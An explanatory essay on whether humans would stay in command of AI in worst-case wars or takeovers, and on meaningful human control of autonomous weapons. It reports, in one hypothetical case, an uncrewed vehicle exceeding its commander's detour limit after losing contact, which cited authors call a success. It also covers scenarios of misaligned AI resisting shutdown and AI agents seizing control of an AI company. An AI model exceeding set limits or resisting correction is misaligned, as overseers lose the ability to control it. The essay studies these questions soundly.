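# Whether humans would stay in command of AI in the worst scenarios, and what meaningful human control requires

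## What does it mean to say that humans would stay in command?

To say that humans would stay in command is to say that even in the worst war fought with artificial intelligence (AI), or started by it, people would still set the aims, give the orders and be able to call a halt. The claim comes up in two debates. Armed forces already use AI to sift intelligence, propose targets and guide drones, and officers, lawyers and legislators argue over how much of the decision to use force may be left to a machine. AI researchers argue over whether highly capable systems might one day act against the people who built them, and whether those people could then stop them.

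The claim that humans would stay in command rests on the fact that humans build AI systems, supply their infrastructure, write the laws that govern them and decide where to use them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) grant all of this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they consider "Humans will remain in control" as an objection to fears of extinction, collapse or a lasting loss of human influence. They answer that these powers work only if the people responsible have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping it. The objection and the answer can both be right, because the objection is mostly about people's authority over AI, which they can hold without being able to use it.

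### Three claims under one wording

The claim that humans would stay in command can be legal, practical or moral. The legal claim is that humans will keep the right to give orders. The practical claim is that they will be able to steer what happens. The moral claim is that societies ought to keep humans in charge, whether or not humans would stay in charge without deliberate effort.

Military usage is closer to the legal claim. The 2021 edition of the US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". It defines control, in its main military sense, as authority that may be less than full command. A separate entry, "command and control system", covers the communications, staff and procedures a commander needs. By these definitions, an officer whose radios have all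 failed can still hold command.

Command is the recognised authority to set a force's aims and limits and to order it to start, change course or stop. Formal authority is broader and covers any right to decide that comes from law, rank or contract, whether or not its holder can use it well. The ability to steer is the actual power to make a system do what one intends, including stopping it in time.

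A hypothetical case shows how someone can be in command legally but not in practice. An admiral sends forty armed, uncrewed boats into a strait with instructions to sink any missile boat that leaves a hostile port before midnight. She may recall them at any time, and nobody else in the navy may overrule her. At ten in the evening the enemy jams the radio link. Twenty minutes later her government signs a ceasefire and tells her to bring the boats home. She gives the order at once, but the boats never receive it, and at eleven they sink two vessels. The admiral is still legally in command, since no one has relieved her and no law has changed, and any inquiry would call her first. But she has had no practical control over the boats since the jamming began.

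The boats need not have malfunctioned, either. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. But it defines failure as a loss of intended functionality, and boats built to keep fighting without a communications link have arguably lost none. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator. The boats kept to the time and place the admiral had set, but her intention changed and she had no way to communicate the change to them.

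She could have had the boats programmed to turn for home whenever the link dropped, so that her earlier decision still controlled them after she lost contact. But the enemy could then send the whole fleet home by jamming the link, and a large part of such weapons' appeal is that they can operate without one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper in favour of legal limits, counts communications-denied environments, where a commander is least able to intervene, among the places where autonomy has genuine value.

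Someone can also have the ability to steer the boats without the authority to do it, as would a technician who could turn them round with a software update. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about AI systems, which may have more technical access than anyone authorised, or may influence the person who has the right to decide.

The moral claim, that humans should stay in command, is separate from both. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a statutory minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *FAQ Artificial intelligence in military domain* holds that AI should support human decisions and should not impair or replace them. Neither position is a forecast, and if anything, a campaign for a law suggests that its backers doubt things will turn out well without one. A 2024 essay in War Room, the online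 journal of the US Army War College, distinguishes "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it" and adds that people at war often do what they should not. It then concludes that moral concerns should not limit the development of military AI, because such objections have rarely stopped a new weapon. This conclusion is weaker, because a rule's poor record gives us reason to expect breaches but doesn't show that the rule is mistaken.

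### Where the person stands and what the machine does

Writers on military AI describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. The US directive uses different names for these roles, but its categories match theirs fairly well.

| Position of the person | What the person does | Nearest US category | The admiral's boats |
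|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | Semi-autonomous weapon system, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected | Each boat would wait for her to pick a target |
| On the loop | Watches and can interrupt | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The boats before ten o'clock |
| Out of the loop | Has no part once the system starts | Autonomous weapon system that no operator can override | The boats after ten o'clock |

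The boats passed from the middle row to the bottom one without anybody on the admiral's side deciding that they should.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The directive includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they don't need the operator's input. The difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is who selects the target. A missile that guides itself after launch is semi-autonomous if a person chose what it would hit. That person can choose a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but a whole model of tank is too general to count.

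These are American definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the US categories depend on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. Even in the United States, people conflate the terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The American wording may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

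A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or plans, which a person then accepts or rejects. Annett and Giordano, in *Losing the Loop*, put these systems at the bottom of a scale of autonomy, where the machine gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations, and human judgment is still active and visible. The Red Cross is more wary, warning that people may rely too heavily on the output. Because the software doesn't carry out attacks itself, rules about autonomous weapons may not cover it. Yet if a person with full authority approves whatever the software proposes, the software may be making most of the choices.

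### Four worst scenarios

Suppose two states go to war and both fight largely with AI forces. The machines on each side work more or less as their makers intended, but the pace of the fighting, the number of machines and broken communications strain command. Staying in command would have to mean that leaders set the aims and limits, that the forces keep to them, and that an order to change course or cease fire arrives soon enough to matter. It cannot mean approving every shot, since commanders have always left most of those decisions to subordinates. The Pentagon's dictionary defines "commander's intent" as a statement of purpose clear enough to let subordinates act without further orders, even when the operation does not go to plan.

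Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that people are still in command today because they approve the final actions in AI-assisted targeting. James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College argues in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that they cannot stay in command, and forecasts that the commander's intent will be the last order a human gives. An essay in War Room predicts an "illusion of human control", in which overloaded officers bundle decisions together or defer to the machine. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) treats how humans will keep control of war at machine speed as an open question.

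A crisis could also escalate faster than leaders can follow. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. AI could contribute to it without firing a weapon, by supplying a false report or leaving leaders less time to think. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders will keep the nuclear decision, mainly because they trust their own judgment too much to give away the most important decision of their lives. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to reserve that decision for humans. The commentary also predicts that the decision will become harder to make well. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Hypersonic gliders manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them late and leaders have less than ten minutes.

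In this scenario, leaders would be in command only if they had an accurate enough picture of events, time to question it and a real option to hold back. Sole authority to launch gives them none of these. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that keeping a human in the loop does not remove the danger, because the human may be acting on a machine's error.

In both of those cases, the machines serve some group of people, even if they make errors. A conflict between people and misaligned AI systems would be different, because a misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. It need not be conscious or hostile to do so. The legal claim to command means little here, since a company's right to switch off its own software does not ensure that it can. People would be in command only if the systems accepted correction and shutdown, or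 if people could contain and stop them by means the systems could not block.

Two writers think humans would survive such a conflict, for different reasons. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects an AI that powerful to value humanity, and expects people to have comparable AI systems on their side. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts for the sake of argument that an AI wants to seize military power, but doubts that it could. Steckler, a former company commander, points out that people operate most US military equipment, lock it up and keep it off the internet. Steckler also quotes the opposing view of the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, that a rogue swarm of AI agents could gain control of an AI company and its future systems when governments and armed forces may depend completely on those systems.

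In the remaining scenario, humans lose command without a battle, by delegating to machines the decisions that people used to make. A society could do this in small, sensible steps until it could no longer take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki break this into stages: consequential authority passes to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. They reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for the end state, in which humanity has lost its influence over the long-term course of civilisation for good, perhaps while living in material comfort.

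Command would then have to mean that people can reverse the delegation. A navy that had used planning software for twenty years, and let its human planners retire, could lawfully switch the software off and then be unable to get fuel to its ships. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem of an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to operate without it. They do not claim that delegation necessarily leads to this, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions able to revise the terms. People who think humans would stay in command can also point out that institutions adapted to aviation and nuclear energy. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that history as a reason for caution about catastrophic predictions, but not as proof that institutions will adapt to AI soon enough.

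### Why evidence for one scenario does not settle another

Each scenario strains a different link, so a finding about one link may not apply to the next. A war in which officers approved every strike would show that people and communications could cope at that tempo with machines that carried out their orders, but not that people could control a machine that evaded its orders. A laboratory test in which an AI system resisted shutdown would bear on the misaligned case but not on the admiral's problem, since her boats would have turned round if the message had got through. The argument that no leader will give up the nuclear decision is a good one about authority, but a leader who keeps that decision could still be misled by a false report that arrives with only six minutes left. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same caution within a single pathway, where proof that a failure can start is not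 proof that it will spread or that nobody could recover from it.

The same fact can be reassuring in one scenario and worrying in another. Steckler's locked-up, hand-operated equipment is reassuring if the adversary is a rogue AI. But if the adversary is another state, and Lacey is right about the pace of the next war, an army that keeps people at the controls will lose. One scenario can also lead to another. A fast crisis may turn into a war between states, and the pressure of that war may drive the delegation to AI that Cotra's takeover scenario depends on.

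## What makes human control over a machine meaningful?

"Meaningful human control" means human control that is more than a formality. The phrase goes back to a dispute over a British promise. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaign group Article 36, compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's guidance, a 2011 doctrine note. In the note, the ministry imagined a drone that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data, without asking anyone. It thought this would be entirely legal if the controlling system could apply the laws of war.

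The minister and the ministry did not strictly contradict each other. Some person always sets some of the limits of a mission, so a government can truthfully say that almost any weapon is under human control. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to exclude that answer, and demanded control over each individual attack. Under its terms, the operator and the planners must know enough about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

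The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than its definition. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credited Article 36 with coining the phrase and noted that people had begun to leave off the words about individual attacks. The omission matters because a navy can have excellent control over a type of missile, including who may store it and who may fire it, but very little control over what one missile hits.

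Heather Roff, a researcher in international relations, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to define the concept more fully for diplomats in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding why, is not really in control. From these they developed four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human action, with a chance to intervene in time; and accountability.

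Roff and Moyes spread these elements over the whole life of a weapon, from design to any later inquiry, but they insisted on control low in the chain of command. The law on precautions addresses those who plan or decide on an attack, and someone has to apply it to each attack, so a general does not control the attacks in a campaign just by approving the campaign. They worried that armed forces would otherwise stretch the word "attack" to cover whatever an autonomous weapon did over a wide area and a long time, until one human judgment at the start counted as judgment about all of it.

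### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered a theory of what control is, which a list of things that help control does not provide. They drew on a long philosophical debate about when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them, and thought the answer might also apply to actions people perform through machines.

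They began with "guidance control", an idea that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A process responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic man who stays indoors while someone lies injured in the street may see why he should go out, but his phobia keeps him from acting on such reasons, so he lacks guidance control. A brainwashed man may respond well to reasons and still lack it, because the reasons are someone else's. A woman who settles an important question by tossing a coin does own the result, because she knew she was relying on chance.

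Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. If responsibility instead depended on some special power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine would end responsibility for it. A compatibilist can treat the machine as part of the process by which a person acts, and ask whether the whole arrangement of people, software and weapon responds to reasons and belongs to someone.

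Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. To make this precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would have happened if things had been otherwise. Suppose an officer relies on a sensor to learn whether there are children at a target. The sensor tracks that fact if both of these statements are true:

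- If there were children at the target, the sensor would report children.
- If there were no children at the target, the sensor would not report any.

The system must track the officer's reasons in the same way, so that if she had good reason to change the plan, its behaviour would change too. A good record does not prove that a system does this. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking does not have to be perfect, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

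Ownership becomes the tracing condition. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. For a machine, at least one person who designs, deploys or operates it must be in a position to understand what it can do and what its use may cause. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account. The condition helps prevent harm as well as assign blame, because a person who understands the machine and knows that its actions will count as theirs has the means and the motive to prevent harm.

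### One munition, several colonels

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. One such weapon, Israel's Harpy NG, can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attack them with no further human action, according to *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021).

In a hypothetical case, a colonel sends a weapon of this kind over a desert valley for three hours to destroy air-defence radars. A village with a school lies at one end of the valley. At the other end, fifteen kilometres away, the enemy has built concrete emplacements, some of which hold radars. The weapon homes in on military radar signals and cannot detect people or buildings. The colonel can set an outer boundary for its search but cannot exclude areas inside that boundary. She knows all this, and knows that she will answer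 for whatever the weapon hits. She wants the radars destroyed and nobody in the village hurt.

Both conditions hold. Tracking holds because it is a property of the whole arrangement, and although the munition cannot recognize the school, nothing it can attack in this valley is near a child. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly say that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Tracing holds because the colonel understands both the weapon and her own position.

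Suppose the radars were on lorries and everything else stayed the same. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy could then drive a radar up to a school or hospital. The colonel expects the lorries to stay where they have been for weeks. But if one did park beside the school, she would want the munition to spare that lorry, and it would attack anyway. Tracking therefore fails, even if no lorry moves that day and the munition hits only what she wanted, because the condition concerns what the system would have done if one had parked there. Tracing still holds, since she knew the weapon's limits when she launched it.

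In another version of the case, the radars are back in concrete, but the colonel has had only one morning of training and believes that the munition recognises civilian buildings and avoids them. The engineers know that it does not, but they regard its use as the army's responsibility. The munition destroys the radars exactly as before, so tracking holds, but tracing fails because no single person both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this gap between programmers and commanders. The gap does no harm in this valley, but it probably will when the colonel sends the munition over a town.

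The theory gives an awkward result if the radars are on lorries again and the colonel understands the munition perfectly but does not care about the school. Tracking is then satisfied, because the munition responds to the reasons of the person who deploys it, even though they are bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result for a commander who knowingly uses an incapable weapon in an unlawful attack. In their view meaningful control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable, and an attack like this one is a deliberate crime with an obvious culprit.

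*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a stricter view, held by the philosopher Veluwenkamp. On this view, the system must respond to the considerations that actually count for or against an action, whatever its operator cares about. The indifferent colonel's munition would then not be under human control. But Veluwenkamp also warns that if a reason counts equally for everyone, a system that tracks it is not tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking no longer helps to show who is responsible.

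### Three roles for the human

Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, instead work out what human control requires from the objections to autonomous weapons. They conclude that these objections imply three roles for the human.

The human must be a "fail-safe actor" who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. This would matter even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, because machines make different ones. Older image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Newer systems may not make such crude mistakes, but the argument holds as long as they still make some that a person would catch.

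The human must also be an "accountability attractor", someone who can be held responsible for what the weapon does. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander whose weapon did something she could not foresee may have had neither, and the engineers can say their part was small. There may then be no one to convict for an act that would have been a crime if a soldier had done it. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think state compensation would make up for this, because criminal law also serves to declare the act wrong and punish individuals for it.

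Finally, the human must be a "moral agency enactor", so that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives, including those of enemy soldiers. This role is the most contested. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks a machine that attacks a combatant by algorithm is no more disrespectful than a lion that hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a decision to kill involves more than checking that the target is legitimate. Their answer will persuade mainly those who already think the victim is owed a human decision, and the role by itself sets few requirements for how carefully the human must decide.

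These roles require more than tracking and tracing do. The well-informed colonel with her fixed radars can be held accountable, and she arguably exercised moral agency when she chose the valley. But she cannot act as a fail-safe once the munition is in the air.

No single arrangement secures all three roles for every weapon without unacceptable drawbacks. The Dutch government counts human planning before launch as sufficient control. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this can work for targets that planners already know about, but not for a munition that searches for hours while the scene below changes. Forbidding all autonomy would outlaw defences that few people object to, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. A human supervisor with a veto is enough for Iron Dome, but would have little real control over a very fast offensive weapon.

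They therefore propose if-then rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of human control. An earlier paper, *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), numbers the levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The last column below also draws on the 2021 paper.

| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
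|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Everywhere |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Targets chosen by humans in planning, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can override it | Purely defensive systems that fire at objects such as rockets |
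| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human part | Nowhere, unless the limits of time and space are so tight that the choice of target is really the human's |

L1 and L2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on every exception. The colonel's munition operates at L5, and Amoroso and Tamburrini count loitering as a reason for more human control, so they would almost certainly forbid the flight even though it satisfied both tracking and tracing. British experience partly supports their caution. An early version of the Brimstone missile could only find targets on its own. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

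### Is the standard usable?

Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that "meaningful human control" is still not a clear, enforceable standard. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Zamani finds that Article 36's original paper uses the phrase both as a duty that applies to each attack and as a test of which weapons to prohibit. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General reported a list of elements that states had proposed for it. Zamani objects that the list mixes legal requirements, such as exercising judgment as far as the law demands, with technical ones, such as being able to switch a system off. The list also fits some weapons badly, since nobody can recall certain munitions after activation, yet it is fairly easy to say who is accountable for them.

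UNIDIR had answered a similar complaint in 2014 by pointing out that the laws of war contain other terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". Roff and Moyes say that "meaningful" was only ever a placeholder for a definition that policymakers still had to work out. These points fairly defend a principle for negotiators, but they do not help an official who has to pass or fail a particular weapon. The if-then rules would help, but every exception would have to be negotiated. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a scored test with thresholds, in which the power to override carries the most weight. Officials could enforce a score, but setting the weights would decide in advance the question that people dispute. The colonel's munition, for example, would presumably score badly on override however well it tracked her reasons.

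Zamani suggests using the phrase "meaningful human control" for design, legal review and rule-making, not as a test on the battlefield. This would make it easier to apply, but would give up the control over individual attacks that Article 36 wanted.

Another objection is that the phrase ignores how armed forces plan attacks. Merel Ekelhof, whose research draws on conversations with more than 50 targeting practitioners, makes this case in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog. In her example, an F-16 pilot is ordered to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other people have already identified the compound, estimated the harm to civilians, chosen the weapon and approved the target. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch, usually without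 ever seeing the target. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis. If meaningful control has to lie with the person at the trigger, this routine mission may well lack it. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people across the targeting process.

That is a good argument against looking only at the pilot. But Article 36 asked for both planners and operators to be informed, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to the whole organisation. The F-16 mission meets both standards fairly well because people examined this particular compound and approved an attack on it, whereas nobody in the colonel's chain of command has examined the particular radar that her munition will hit. Spreading control across an organisation does make tracing harder, since knowledge of the weapon and responsibility for its use can end up with different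 people.

### Command in place of control

The remaining objection is that close supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them enough to keep them under direct human control. The enemy can jam a constant link to a supervisor, and waiting for a human slows the machine down.

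One proposal is to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". It is modeled on mission command, a practice with Prussian roots in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. The term is credited to Devitt (2023), whose version was closer to the directives that patients write about their future medical care, with well-bounded instructions given in advance for a range of situations.

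Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented battle. A soldier needs surgery, aircraft cannot get through, and the commander entrusts the casualty to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly covered one, prioritises concealment over speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that does not get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

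The proposal deals well with Ekelhof's objection, because it starts from how armed forces already divide decisions. It also removes the burden of constant supervision. It does less about vagueness, since someone would have to put a commander's intent into a form that a machine can process. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding. They define meaningful human control rather narrowly, as direct oversight with the capacity to intervene, which the theory of tracking and tracing never required.

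Whether command lowers the standard depends on whether the machine may exceed its limits. In the story, the 5 per cent limit stopped applying as soon as the radio failed. That is probably right for an ambulance, since waiting could have killed the patient. But suppose the colonel's munition loses its link and detects a radar two kilometres outside the boundary she set. If it may exceed its limits to serve her wider intent, it may attack and seek approval only when it is too late to stop the attack. Hepworth and colleagues want certified behaviour within set bounds, but they recommend their concept for all military AI, including weapons, and present the unapproved detour as a success.

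They also place accountability "at the gestalt level of a military unit", while insisting that humans remain accountable. But a unit in which each person understands only one part of the machine would fail the tracing condition, and criminal courts try individuals. Mission command among humans depends on mutual trust, which they concede a machine cannot share. Baum and colleagues point out that human subordinates pick up a superior's unstated aims through training and shared work, and that the superior can ask them whether they see why something matters. Neither is reliably available with an AI agent.

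As it stands, then, meaningful human command lowers the standard on limits and on individual accountability. It would be hard to distinguish from meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, if lost communications could never loosen a limit on the use of force and if one officer who understood the machine were accountable for each mission.

### Can a system track reasons if nobody can intervene?

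Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a person can, in principle, be in control of a machine in the morally important sense without being close to its effects in space or time. They agree to this extent with the legal scholar Roorda, who argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep control of an autonomous weapon even if no human takes part in the attack, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand such weapons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with people working alongside swarms of machines, similarly treats intervention as part of meaningful control only "where feasible".

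Baum and colleagues show how control in advance might work for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a decent reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it mostly turns away her students, and she takes her duty to mentor them seriously. Checking every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and no single message would have revealed the pattern. She therefore has to set out her broader commitments beforehand, along with the conditions under which the agent must come back to her, then inspect the results and revise her instructions. Baum and colleagues mean this to complement intervention, not replace it. The approach also depends on having another chance to put things right, which the research leader has the following week but a colonel whose munition has hit a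 school does not.

The colonel's case suggests that a system can track her reasons without anyone able to intervene, as long as it can detect and act on anything that could happen before it finishes and would change her mind. That is believable for a munition that spends ten minutes over fixed radars. Over nine hours, a lorry may move, a unit may surrender, or two governments may sign a ceasefire, which the munition could not detect, just as the admiral's boats could not. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar point about commanders, who can control an outcome only if the battlefield resembles their picture of it, and who have less reason to trust that picture when the scene is cluttered and changing.

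There is a case for keeping the power to interrupt a system even when it seems to track the right reasons. Relying on tracking alone requires identifying in advance everything that matters and confirming that the system responds to it. The wolf classifier shows how easily a system can pass its tests while responding to the wrong thing. Someone with the power to step in may notice such a mistake in time to stop the attack.

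## What have states promised about human control of military AI?

Governments have made several promises about human control of military AI, but the official texts mostly don't use the phrase "meaningful human control". They refer to human judgment, human involvement or just "control", and these terms set different requirements. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. These were the main commitments and proposals as of early December 2026.

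| Commitment or proposal | What it asks of people | Whom it binds | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomy in weapons, 2023 edition | To exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The US Department of Defense, as internal policy | Fielding a weapon that leaves no room for such judgment, or skipping a required review |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | To keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, politically but not legally | Letting a machine decide on a launch |
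| Shenzhen talks, November 2026, in the American account | To be involved in military decisions made with AI | Both governments, politically at most | A military decision in which no human took part |
| Elements agreed by a UN expert group, September 2026 | To exercise control and judgment so that attacks comply with the laws of war | Nobody, beyond the law that already applies | Only an act that already breaches existing law |
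| Red Cross proposals for a treaty | To keep autonomous weapons within limits on targets, time and area, and to supervise them | Nobody yet | Using an autonomous weapon against people, or outside the limits |

### Judgment without control

The American directive is the most detailed of the commitments in force. It requires the armed forces to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgment, but it doesn't fix those levels. American diplomats argued to the UN expert group in 2018 that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. They also distinguished judgment from control, since an operator who only presses a button whenever the machine recommends a strike may control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment.

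Conversely, the colonel with the fixed radars could not control her munition once it was in the air, but her informed decision to launch it could well satisfy the directive.

Since "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, an outsider would struggle to show that an officer had breached this part of the directive. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and a missing approval is easier to prove. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review, but not the separate legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

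No foreign government or court can enforce the directive, and the US government can rewrite it whenever it chooses. The presidential order of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to rewrite it, a deadline that passed in early September. Because the government can replace the directive within three months, it is weak evidence of what the government would do in a war that lasts for years.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

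In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The 2024 statement covers only the decision itself, so software could detect an attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses, as long as a leader made the final choice, even if that choice was to launch on a false alarm.

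Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's version was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

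The two versions are compatible but commit to different things. Bessent's version covers military decisions broadly, so it would include the decision-support software that rules on autonomous weapons tend to miss. But it requires very little of the human, because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it has still been involved in the decision. The Chinese version requires control, which is more than involvement, but applies to AI in general rather than to any particular military act. Because there is no agreed text, each government can hold the other only to its own recollection of what they said, and neither has named anything that would count as a violation.

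Unofficial work has begun to address this gap. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of steps the two governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such proposals are not binding, but they give officials on both sides a starting point that neither government wrote.

### The word order in Geneva

The broadest talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

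The report includes a definition, which international talks had previously lacked. It covers a combination of weapons and other components, working together, that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that only a system's capability matters, not its intended purpose. The definition should therefore cover a drone that can choose its own targets even if its crew prefers to approve each one. A weapon also stays within the definition if its commander names only a category of target. The chair contrasted this with a case in which planners had themselves identified a particular formation, a distinction similar to one in the American directive.

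In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which left out a weather station that merely sends data to a missile battery. Without those words, Sari writes, a sensor in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could send data to one, a result the drafters may not have intended. States might then have to give the sensor a legal review.

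States found it harder to agree on the human's role. The draft that went into the final week required "human judgement and control". The chair then proposed "control and human judgment", which survived. In the new phrase, "human" describes only the judgment. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one of that week's meetings, records that Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that somebody has to control the weapon continuously. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls on a weapon. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

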